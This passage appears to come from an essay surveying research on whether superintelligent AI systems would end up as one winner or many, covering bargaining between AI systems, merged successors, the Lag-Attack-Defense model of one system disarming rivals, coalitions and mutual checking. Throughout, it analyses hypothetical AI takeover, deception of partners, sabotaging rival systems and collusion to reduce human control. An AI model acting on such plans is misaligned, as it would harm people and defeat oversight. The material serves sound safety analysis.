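None of this requires the players to share a goal or change their own. A paperclip maximiser could let such a program carry out its side of a deal, provided it couldn't overrule the program later. But transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that selection produced.

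Real programs are much harder to check. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify a general program that an opponent has written to deceive. He cites a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary language. One player could share a sum equally or take it all, and a language model read both players' strategies to work out which choice that player's strategy required. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those that would share with it came first. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last. But the language model faithfully applied each player's published strategy. A superintelligence could publish one strategy and follow another, so its partners would also need to know that it was following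 the one it published.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand strategic code. The models read 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. Newer models would probably do better, but these programs were short and not designed to mislead a superintelligence. Even a 1% error rate could be too high for a deal that required one side to disarm permanently.

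### Building a successor together

Two systems that couldn't verify each other could build a third system together, checking every part as they went. It might start as a referee with enough weapons to punish either side for cheating. The two systems could later give it all their resources and shut themselves down.

The transfer would be dangerous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then cheats when the stakes are highest. The two systems could reduce the temptation by transferring their resources in many small steps, so that cheating at any one step would gain little. Each would still need to know that the other had not hidden a factory or a copy of itself.

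The successor also needs a goal. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of the original utility functions,

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂

where the weights reflect each side's bargaining power. The economist John Harsanyi showed that this works well if both sides have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one side without being worse for the other. With shared beliefs, every such policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights.

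### When the partners disagree about the facts

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights are not enough when the two sides have different beliefs. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

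If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each now expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

so both prefer this arrangement. In effect, they have made a bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't settle the bet. If it gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it always halves the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If it gives one of them more than twice the weight of the other, that person always gets everything. No fixed weights give both of them an expected 27.

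Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to change its priorities as it learns. It multiplies each side's starting weight by the probability that side originally assigned to what the agent has since observed. It also judges how well an action would serve each side using that side's own beliefs, updated on those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, because she gave red a probability of 0.9 and he gave it 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

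The effect can build up quickly. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser merge with equal weights. The successor then makes a series of observations, each of which the paperclip maximiser had given a probability of 60% and the staple maximiser 50%. After ten observations, the ratio of the weights is (0.6/0.5)^10, or about 6.2, and paperclips have 86% of the weight. After 20 observations, they have more than 97%. In Blume and Easley's markets, wealth similarly moved towards the traders with more accurate beliefs.

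So two agents with fixed goals can create a system that begins by making both paperclips and staples and ends up making almost nothing but paperclips. Critch and Russell also show that this system behaves like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world only paperclips matter and the paperclip maximiser's beliefs are right, and in the other only staples matter and the staple maximiser's beliefs are right. On this description, the system's utility function never changes, and its priorities shift only because it learns which world is more likely. A change in a system's priorities is therefore poor evidence that its final goal has changed.

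The result assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Fearon, following Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. If so, two superintelligences that shared everything they knew would have no disagreement to bet on, and the weight their successor gives to each one's goals would stay fixed.

Critch and Russell note that a contract of this kind succeeds only if both sides are still willing to uphold it after its bets have been settled. A staple maximiser that still existed would have a strong motive to break away once staples had less than 3% of the weight. The merger would be safer if the staple maximiser had already shut itself down, though it might refuse to do so for this reason.

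### Avoiding wasteful competition

Systems that don't want to merge can still gain by agreeing to compete less. Suppose two systems each have 100 units of resources and spend 30 of them on weapons to match the other. If both cut this to 10, neither gains a military advantage and each has 20 more units for its own goals. Neither would make the cut alone, so each needs a way to check that the other has made it too.

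Critch and Russell had a race between nations in mind. Two nations that can't agree on what a shared AI system should do may each rush to build their own, which will leave each less time to make its system safe. A shared system that allowed for their different beliefs would be more attractive to both, and so might make a race less likely.

An agreement to stop wasting resources also weakens selection. Suppose a system has been falling behind its rival because it uses some of its resources to protect its goal. If the rival can no longer turn its faster growth into military power, the system can keep protecting its goal indefinitely.

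### Who might refuse or escape a bargain

Fearon's argument doesn't apply to states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, because in his model that enjoyment makes the cost of war negative. If A enjoys war so much that its net cost is −0.3, it needs a share of at least 0.9 to keep the peace, and B will allow it no more than 0.7. If A's net cost is only −0.05, it would accept any share above 0.65, so the two could still agree on a share between 0.65 and 0.7. Agents with locust-like values might be as hard to satisfy as a state that strongly enjoys war.

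Distance makes cheating harder to punish. If two systems are 1,000 light years apart and one breaks a deal, the other can't find out for at least 1,000 years, and any response will take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. They could station jointly built referees in each other's territory, but the referees' goals would have to stay the same for thousands of years without supervision. A system that couldn't stop the referees' goals from drifting might not be able to keep its bargains either.

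Agreement also gets harder as the number of systems grows. Two systems need only one agreement, but 100 would need 4,950 if each pair negotiated separately. A general treaty would avoid this, though somebody would still have to check that all 100 were complying. The experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner involved only two players at a time, so they are little evidence of how well larger groups would manage this.

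New systems may also keep appearing. If anyone with enough computing power can create one, the original parties may keep their promises to each other and still lose ground to newcomers that were not part of the bargain. Selection among goals would then continue unless the parties admitted newcomers on acceptable terms or controlled who could build them.

### After a successful bargain

A bargain that overcame all these obstacles would end the multipolar competition that optimists rely on. Its members would have a shared way to enforce their agreement and prevent newcomers from upsetting it. They could still have different goals, but they would act as one bloc towards everyone else, so the outcome would be unipolar. Any paperclip maximiser among them would no longer face selection, even if it would have done badly in a longer contest.

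People might have no part in the bargain. What each side gets depends on how well it could do by fighting. Suppose an alliance of AI systems would have a 99% chance of winning a war against people, and that fighting would do harm equal to 0.5% of the prize to the alliance and 10% to people. The alliance would give up at most 1.5% of the prize to avoid the war, while people would do better to accept nothing than to fight. A 1.5% share of the solar system's resources could support people in great comfort, but the model does not imply that they would get any of it. They could demand more while they were still powerful, but the systems might not keep the deal once people could no longer enforce it.

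People would have better prospects if a member of the alliance had human flourishing as a goal. An aligned system with a tenth of the alliance's power might secure about a tenth of the resources for people. The deal that protected the paperclip maximiser from competition would protect this system too, even though it had vulnerable people to look after.

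## First-mover advantage and how long competition would last

A paperclip maximiser could avoid a long contest by bargaining with its rivals or by disarming them early. Even if Land and lumpenspace are right that its fixed goal would make it lose a long contest, early disarmament could end the competition before that handicap had time to matter.

The earlier growth model gives an idea of what a head start is worth. Suppose the paperclip maximiser begins *h* doublings ahead of its rival, but the burden of its fixed goal slows its growth by a fraction *c*. Once the rival has doubled its resources *n* times, the paperclip maximiser's resources divided by the rival's come to

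2^(*h* − *cn*)

so it stays ahead until *n* reaches *h*/*c*. With a head start of one doubling and a burden of 1%, the rival needs 100 doublings to catch up. With a burden of 10% it needs ten. If resources double every month, the paperclip maximiser has more than eight years in the first case and ten months in the second to find a way of ending the contest.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The lead a system needs for a decisive strategic advantage depends on what its rivals can do. A slight lead might be enough if the system could break into its rivals' computers and delete the rivals, but a much larger lead might not be if the rivals had hidden backup copies of themselves.

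In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader gets there, the follower is three months short of the crossover. The lag is still six months, but the leader's last three months have made the gap in ability enormous. Bostrom thought this would give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage.

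### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree about what decides such a case. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, everything turns on whether the second system can protect itself before the first one strikes. The model has four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (*T*) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
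- Lag time (*L*) is the gap between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (*A*) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*D*) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack means any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, its earliest possible attack comes at *T* + *A*. The second system's earliest possible defence comes at *L* + *T* + *D*. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

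*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose takeoff takes 90 days, the second system is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes three. The first system can attack on day 120, but the second has its defence ready on day 108, so both survive. If takeoff took 900 days, both dates would come 810 days later and the result would be the same. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reject Bostrom's reasoning. In their model, a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up makes no difference unless it changes the lag, the attack time or the defence time.

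The inequality favours the attacker. A second system that can build a defence exactly as fast as the first can prepare an attack will still lose, because it started later.

### Six orderings and a probability

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to get a probability that the first system prevails from rough beliefs about which time will be longest. The lag, the defence time and the attack time can be ranked by length in six ways. In four of these, the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so the first system is certain to prevail. In the other two, the attack time is the longest, and the result depends on whether the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time.

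Their example is somebody who expects the lag to be a matter of months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack:

| Order, longest first | Outcome | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Unipolar | 0.01 |
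| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the sum | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the sum | 0.04 |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the first system might also prevail in the last two rows. The figure depends almost entirely on the beliefs that the second system will be months behind and that an attack will take only days, and it isn't a forecast. Someone who expected attacks to take years would get a very different number.

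People with more definite beliefs can describe each length of time by a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In one of the paper's examples, the lag has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack time a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The first system prevails if *L* + *D* − *A* is above zero. If the three are independent, this quantity also follows a bell curve, with

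mean: 15 + 3 − 30 = −12

standard deviation: √(9 + 1 + 9) ≈ 4.4

Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3%. But this assumes a precise estimate of the lag. If the lag's standard deviation were 10 instead of 3, the chance would rise to about 13%. Nobody can predict the gap between two superintelligences to within a few days, so extreme probabilities in either direction are suspect.

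Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards a unipolar outcome. They tentatively argue that defence will take longer than attack, drawing on Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's research into computer security. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has looked hard enough to find one flaw, they will probably have found different ones, and the attack will work. Defence may gain the advantage once the defender can find nearly all the flaws.

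The advantage might shift to the defender only once both sides are very good at finding flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. If that probability is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. At 50%, the attacker is almost certain to find one. At 99%, the chance is back to 63%, and at 99.9% it is just under 10%. In this example, better searching by both sides helps the attacker until the probability of finding each flaw reaches 50%.

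The lag between the leading project and the next should shrink as more projects take part, because another project is then more likely to be close behind the leader. The lag could be long if ability comes in sudden jumps, since some time may pass before a second project makes the same jump.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted the paper as a draft and asked for comments. The Center for AI Safety's profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* gives a journal for another paper by the pair but not for this one, so the model may never have been peer reviewed.

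### What the model assumes

The simple version rests on eight assumptions, besides the one that both systems take equally long over each step:

- The first system can attack or get on with other things, and the second can defend or get on with other things.
- Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- There are only two systems.
- An attack works if, and only if, its target has no finished defence.
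- They interact only once.
- Each decides without knowing what the other has decided.
- They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that letting either system attack or defend changes little. An attack by the second system succeeds only if its lag behind the leader plus its attack time is less than the time the leader needs to defend itself (*L* + *A* < *D*). With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30 days, it would succeed only if the leader needed more than 45 days. By attacking, the second system also risks having no defence when the leader strikes, so it will usually prefer to defend.

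Letting the systems choose whether to fight makes more difference, because the choice depends on what they want. Let *w* be the value that the leader places on attacking and winning, *f* the value of attacking and failing, and *s* the value of leaving its rival alone. It attacks if its chance of winning is above

(*s* − *f*) / (*w* − *f*)

If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, *s* equals *f* and any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. Suppose instead that failure means destruction, so *f* is 0, winning everything is worth 1, and peace would leave the leader with half of all resources. A paperclip maximiser that values resources in proportion to the paperclips they will make values peace at 0.5, so it attacks if its chance of success is above 50%. A system that can get 90% of what it wants from half the resources values peace at 0.9, so it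 attacks only if its chance is above 90%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour building systems with bounded utility functions, which cap how much any outcome can be worth. This is relevant to the paperclip maximiser because its goal calls for a very large number of paperclips. An agent whose goals changed but were just as large would attack at the same odds of success, while an agent with a fixed goal of only a million paperclips would have little to gain by attacking anyone.

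Doubt about who is ahead discourages attack. Suppose a system knows that six months separate it from its rival but thinks either is equally likely to be in the lead. An attack takes one month to prepare and a defence takes two, and an attack succeeds only if it is ready before the rival's defence. Counting from when the leader starts, if the system is ahead, its attack will be ready after one month and its rival's defence after eight, so the attack will succeed. If it is behind, its attack will be ready after seven months and its rival's defence could be ready after two, so the attack would fail. The system would be certain to succeed if it knew it was ahead, but with this doubt it has only a 50% chance. It also has more reason to build a defence, because its rival may already be preparing to strike.

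This is the reverse of Fearon's result, in which hidden information causes wars that better-informed rivals would avoid. The results differ because Fearon's states can make deals. Knowing your rival's strength helps you find terms that you both prefer to fighting, but if no deal is possible, it only helps you predict whether you would win.

Having more systems also makes a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat each rival before that rival finishes its defence. If the leader had a 90% chance against each of ten rivals, and these chances were independent, it would have a 35% chance of beating them all. Real chances would not be independent, because all ten rivals might share a flaw, which would improve the leader's odds, but the leader would also have to divide its efforts, which would reduce them.

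The dispute with Bostrom depends most on the assumption that an attack is certain either to work or to fail. If the chance of success instead depends on how capable each side is when the attack comes, the shape of takeoff matters after all. In Bostrom's example, the leader would have a much better chance in month 12, when it is a superintelligence and the follower is still far from being one, than in month six. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this but leave open which assumption is more realistic.

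They say less about the other assumptions. If the second system could see an attack coming, the leader would have to consider how likely its preparations were to provoke a defence. They doubt that the second system would gain by bargaining, because the leader could accept its concessions and attack later anyway. But if trade were valuable enough for the leader to keep its word, both systems might survive.

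### How fast a lead grows

In January 2026, Beren Millidge argued that a system could become a singleton only if its abilities doubled many times before any other system reached the same stage. He agrees that the gap between the leader and the next system is crucial, but he also treats the speed of growth as central. If the leader's abilities double every *d* months and the gap is *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a gap of six months, this factor is 2 if doubling takes six months, 4 if it takes three, 64 if it takes one, and about 67 million if it takes a week.

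Some earlier writers expected doublings within hours or even seconds because they assumed an AI system would think at roughly the speed of a computer chip. Millidge points out that today's systems produce at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) per second, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead would complete one or two rounds of improvement. It would also need more chips and electricity, and people can't build factories and power stations in seconds. He allows that a system might improve faster by learning as it works, or by rewriting the ordinary software around its neural network, but it is unclear how far that could go.

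Whether the lead then widens or narrows depends on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose a system's rate of improvement is proportional to its current ability raised to a power *r*. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is a half, each doubling takes longer than the last, and ability grows as the square of time. If *r* is 2, ability would become infinite after a finite time, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth sooner. The table shows the leader's ability divided by the follower's when the follower stays six months behind. It assumes that ability doubles every three months when *r* is 1 and would become infinite after 24 months when *r* is 2.

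| Months since the follower started | *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Bostrom's example resembles the last column. Millidge suspects the truth is closer to the first column. Language models improve by roughly equal steps only when developers multiply the resources used to train them, and progress in training methods has been fairly steady while the field has grown very quickly. He contrasts this with the long exponential improvement of computer chips, which as far as he knows didn't need exponentially growing investment. He calls the evidence circumstantial. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2022), argues more firmly that the idea of self-improving systems quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends on scientifically implausible assumptions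 about growth.

### Turning ability into victory

A large lead in ability helps only if the leader can use it before its rivals catch up. Millidge thinks the quickest method would be to break into rival developers' computers and either delete their systems or introduce small faults that nobody notices. If rivals are only months behind, earning enough money to buy all the world's chips would probably take too long, and so would winning political power, since elections are years apart. A leader might also spread false research results to mislead its competitors.

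He thinks defence generally has the advantage in computer attacks, especially when the defenders have capable AI systems of their own, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attack probably does. But he is torn, because he also suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be extremely good at attacking. In their model, the disagreement is about *A* and *D*, and we may not learn much about either from evidence on human hackers and security engineers.

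Millidge points out that good defences against a misaligned system would also stop an aligned one from disarming its misaligned rivals. Someone who feared any single winner would have a reason to race even with no hope of coming first, because a closer follower gives the leader less time to act.

The leading AI system might gain control gradually, without a decisive moment. Millidge compares this kind of competition to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire has more cities and so produces more science and soldiers, which it uses to win more land. Eventually one player becomes so strong that the outcome is settled well before the game ends. If AI systems grow like this, a lead of a few months could turn into control without anyone being able to say when the other systems lost their chance to catch up.

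How much a head start matters depends again on speed. If two systems grow at the same exponential rate, the leader's share of their combined resources stays constant. With a six-month lead, that share is about 59% if resources double every year and over 98% if they double every month, in which case the leader hardly needs to attack. The share rises further if bigger systems also grow at a faster rate. Human organisations often slow down as they get larger because their members misunderstand each other and pursue their own interests. Millidge thinks AI systems might largely avoid this, since copies could exchange their internal states directly. They would avoid it most easily if all the copies kept the same goal, so a system that prevents its goals from drifting would have an advantage.

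### Coalitions against the leader

When several people play games like *Civilization*, they often join forces against a player who is pulling far ahead. Millidge expects AI systems to do the same if none has won outright early on, much as he thinks European states did in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In these games, alliances shift for a while and then settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength, which can stay deadlocked until the end. He adds that players form alliances more readily than historical states did, because they can talk to each other instantly and mostly care only about winning.

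The same formula gives a rough idea of when a coalition could work. If the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as strong as each follower, and strengths add up, a coalition needs more than 2^(*L*/*d*) followers to outweigh it. With a six-month gap, five followers are enough if strength doubles every three months, but 65 are needed if it doubles every month. Strengths may not add up, however. In chess, for example, a thousand beginners voting on each move would still lose to a good player.

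A coalition also depends on the kind of trust that proved fragile in the bargaining models. If a leader has 40% of all resources and three others have 20% each, the three together have 60%. But if the leader persuades one of them to stay neutral, the other two can only match it. Each of the three would also like the others to do most of the fighting.

If coalitions hold, competition could last a very long time, but this wouldn't necessarily eliminate fixed-goal systems. A coalition forms against the strongest system, whatever that system wants. Its members need every ally they can get, so they have a reason to protect even a weak paperclip maximiser on their side. Two balanced blocs could each contain several systems that would have lost on their own. Optimists need competition to be both long and harsh on the slower competitors, but coalitions, which are the most likely reason for it to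 last, would also protect some of those competitors.

Millidge sees a second chance for one system to win when systems begin sending self-copying probes to other stars. Attacking an established defender across such distances is probably very difficult, so the first system to settle a region is likely to keep it. A system that couldn't destroy its rivals on Earth might still be able to stop them from launching probes, for instance by controlling most of the Sun's energy. It would then get almost everything beyond the solar system. But it might have to keep blocking its rivals for thousands or even millions of years. In that time, even a slight handicap in growth could make it lose the control it needed, so a fixed goal might matter more here than in the first race.

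Millidge leans towards a multipolar outcome because so many conditions have to hold for a singleton to emerge. He also thinks it would be foolish to be confident about any of this.

### Does a fixed goal save time?

In a short race, a goal affects the outcome through the time it takes up. Carlsmith's point that agents who reflect less might have an edge is stronger here than in a long contest. Suppose a flexible system starts 30 days before a paperclip maximiser, an attack takes 15 days and a defence takes ten. The flexible system can spend almost 25 days considering what it ought to want and still win, because its attack would finish before the maximiser's defence was ready on day 40. If it spends 40 days on the question before completing its takeoff, the maximiser is ten days ahead and can win, because its attack would finish on day 45 and the flexible system's defence would not be ready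 until day 50.

A system whose goals can change could win first and reflect afterwards, just as a paperclip maximiser can win first and make paperclips afterwards. It loses time only if it won't attack until it has thought about whether it should. A system with a fixed goal can have the same scruple. If its goal were human flourishing, it would want to be very sure before it did anything drastic. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a similar disadvantage, an "alignment tax" that might leave aligned systems slightly less capable than others because their designers had to meet extra requirements.

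A paperclip maximiser has its own reason to improve itself slowly, because it has to make sure that each new version will still want paperclips. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a neural network, so the system might have to solve that problem before it would risk becoming much more intelligent. A system that didn't mind what its successors wanted could skip the checks and improve faster.

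The model can include such delays if each system has its own takeoff time. Writing 1 for the leader and 2 for the follower, the leader prevails when

*T*₁ + *A*₁ < *L* + *T*₂ + *D*₂

If takeoff would otherwise last 200 days and checking adds 10%, the paperclip maximiser loses 20 days. That could decide a race between systems a week apart, but it hardly matters if the paperclip maximiser began six months ahead. The fastest system in a short race is therefore one that neither questions its goal nor guards it. A paperclip maximiser saves time by not questioning its goal but spends time guarding it, and it is unclear whether questioning or guarding takes longer.

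A long lead also makes differences between goals less important in deciding which system wins. A system that is far enough ahead wins whatever its goal is, so competition doesn't select the goal. A small difference in speed can decide which goal prevails only when the systems are close together.

### Would the winner keep its goal?

Lumpenspace's *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* addresses the possibility of an early victory in a section on the "singleton objection", and calls early lock-in its critics' strongest argument.

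Lumpenspace replies that a singleton can't stop thinking once it has won. It has to watch for new threats, including some it can't foresee, while repairing itself, running a solar system and keeping its own descendants under control. All of this takes intelligence, so a system that stopped learning in order to make paperclips might lose control.

One commenter wondered whether being a singleton is so hard, since the largest organisations on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. A stable singleton might therefore exist before anyone settles other planets, and it might then find much the same conditions wherever it expanded. Lumpenspace conceded that a single authority might come to control everything, but denied that it would escape selection. Rome and the British Empire each dominated their surroundings for a time, then stagnated and broke up, and their parts went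 on competing. A singleton would likewise have to keep becoming more intelligent or fall apart.

This may well show that a singleton has to keep learning, but a paperclip maximiser can learn for the sake of making paperclips. If security permanently took up half of its resources, the lost growth would be disastrous in a race with a rival that didn't have this burden. Without a rival, it would still make half as many paperclips. Lumpenspace's main argument requires that the resources spent on guarding and translating a goal let a competitor pull ahead, and a singleton has no competitor.

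Continued learning threatens the system's goal only if it changes what the system wants or if part of the system breaks away, and both are possible. Lumpenspace argues that real neural networks are messy physical things, without a neat utility function separate from everything else. Taylor describes a mind whose cleverer components learn to work around a simple one, and such a system might lose its goal this way while becoming more intelligent. A singleton with billions of copies would also have to keep them all loyal.

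The comparison with empires is weaker. Rulers die, and their successors and provincial governors have their own interests. A digital system can correct errors in its copies, and it can take as long as it likes over a dangerous upgrade because no rival is catching up. A system that had mastered goal preservation before it won would probably be at little risk of drifting, but one that hadn't, perhaps because it had rushed, might be at serious risk.

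Drift could also be slow. If a singleton with the goal of making paperclips had a 0.1% chance of losing that goal each century, it would still have a 37% chance of keeping it for 100,000 years. A later change of goal would not help people if the system had dismantled Earth in its first year. Lumpenspace admits that early lock-in of a crude goal would make the whole view "much less comforting", even if intelligence won in the end.

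## Whether several superintelligences would be safer for people

If a single superintelligence could keep its goal for 100,000 years, nearly everything would depend on what that goal was. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather not rely so heavily on one system, and they tentatively judge that several superintelligences would be safer for people. They use the Lag-Attack-Defense model to look for ways to make that outcome more likely, such as strengthening every system's defences. They add that anyone who thinks a single system would be safer can reverse the recommendations.

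### A one-in-ten chance of alignment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin their argument with a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats the rest, people have a 10% chance of living under an aligned one. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as people's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in the second case. They argue that people may survive if a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned, but they don't claim that a tenth is always enough.

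The size of this critical mass makes an enormous difference. Suppose that ten systems survive, and that whether one is aligned has no bearing on whether the others are. The chance that exactly *k* of them are aligned is

C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems out of ten. The table compares this case with one in which all ten share one fate, so that they are all aligned with probability 0.1 and otherwise none of them is. In the middle column, each of these two assumptions has a 50% chance of being right.

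| Aligned systems needed | Independent | Either, with equal chance | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| At least 2 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| At least 3 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.1 |
| At least 6 | 0.00015 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| All 10 | 10^−10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

A single system gives people a 0.1 chance of being protected. Ten independent systems give them a better chance if one or two aligned systems are enough to protect them, and a worse chance if three or more are needed.

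How many of the systems must be aligned to keep people safe depends on what the misaligned ones can do. If defence is easy, one aligned system might be able to keep people safe in the territory it controls. If any system could release a plague that nobody can stop, all ten would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

Adding more systems makes the outcome more certain, whether it is safe or unsafe for people. Among 100 independent systems, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned but only a 0.2% chance that at least 20 are. A large population is therefore very likely to be safe if people need a twentieth of the systems on their side, but very unlikely to be safe if they need a fifth.

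Real systems are unlikely to be independent. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, they use similar methods, and smaller developers often copy the leaders. If a shared method gives one system the wrong goal, it may well give the others the wrong goal too. This dependence lowers people's chances if one aligned system would be enough, but raises them if most of the systems have to be aligned.

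If each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, aligned systems hold a tenth of the power on average, whether there is one system or a thousand equally strong ones. People should therefore prefer many systems only if they value a guaranteed tenth of the power more than a 10% chance of all of it. They probably should value it more, since a tenth of the solar system's resources would be far more than people need to live well. But the guarantee is worthless unless the systems that hold the rest leave people alone.

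### Learning from mistakes

A system that will take control of everything has to be aligned at the first attempt, because nobody could correct it afterwards. Millidge thinks a world with many systems would remove this requirement. If the first superintelligence is misaligned but can't overrule everyone else, developers can study what went wrong and do better with the next. He points out that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to devise a method for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without seeing it or anything like it. The methods that now work fairly well came from years of trial and error on earlier models.

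Suppose that developers learn enough from each failure to raise the next system's chance of alignment by ten percentage points, starting from 10%. The chance that at least one of the first five systems is aligned is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85

compared with 0.41 if they learn nothing. But they have to survive their mistakes. If each misaligned system has a 20% chance of doing irreparable damage before the next one arrives, the chance of reaching an aligned system within five attempts falls from 85% to 55%.

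Millidge compares misaligned systems to criminals, who are a sizeable minority in most societies but don't run them. Other people can usually contain criminals because one criminal can't do unlimited damage. The comparison would fail if attack were much easier than defence, since a single system might then destroy a civilisation in which all the other systems were aligned.

### Systems that check one another

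Learning from mistakes also requires somebody to notice them, which people may be unable to do once AI systems are far more intelligent than they are. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed using AI systems to check one another. One system could suggest a plan, others could look for its dangers, and people could decide after hearing the objections. The science fiction writer David Brin argues that people have long restrained the powerful by setting them against each other, as when rival lawyers expose the weak points in each other's cases. He wants AI systems to have separate, traceable identities, so that each has a reputation to lose and can gain by reporting the others.

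The obvious danger is that the systems will side with one another instead. They might all prefer that people have less control, and each could stay quiet about the others' preparations. But large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. If each member has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, ten members keep it secret 60% of the time, but 100 members do so less than 1% of the time. As in the thought experiment, this protection depends on the systems being different. If all 100 are copies that make the same decision, the plot stays secret 95% of the time.

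Drexler's answer is to use systems with different training and tasks, and to limit what they remember and how they communicate. That should make a conspiracy harder to organise, but the systems would also need a reason to expose it. If a plot has a 50% chance of giving each of ten systems a tenth of everything, a system that values resources in proportion to their amount would value its place in the plot at 5% of everything. People would have to offer an informer more than that, and the informer would have to believe they would keep their promise.

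Mutual checking is therefore most promising while people still own most of the world's resources and can decide how AI systems communicate. It is much less promising among superintelligences that have already escaped human control, as in the paperclip argument.

### Selection for selfish traits

Even if most systems were aligned at first, competition might gradually favour those that were not. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. Natural selection happens wherever members of a population differ, some differences affect how many copies they leave, and the copies inherit those differences. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet these conditions. In nature, selection usually favours creatures that put themselves or their relatives first, and he expects it to favour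 AI systems with little regard for people.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems could meet Hendrycks's conditions but deny that his conclusion follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many offspring they leave. But people decide which dogs breed, and have often killed or refused to breed those that attack them. As a result, many breeds are gentle and obedient.

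The philosophers Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which models to train, copy and withdraw. But the two philosophers stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could choose the AI systems that were best at killing.

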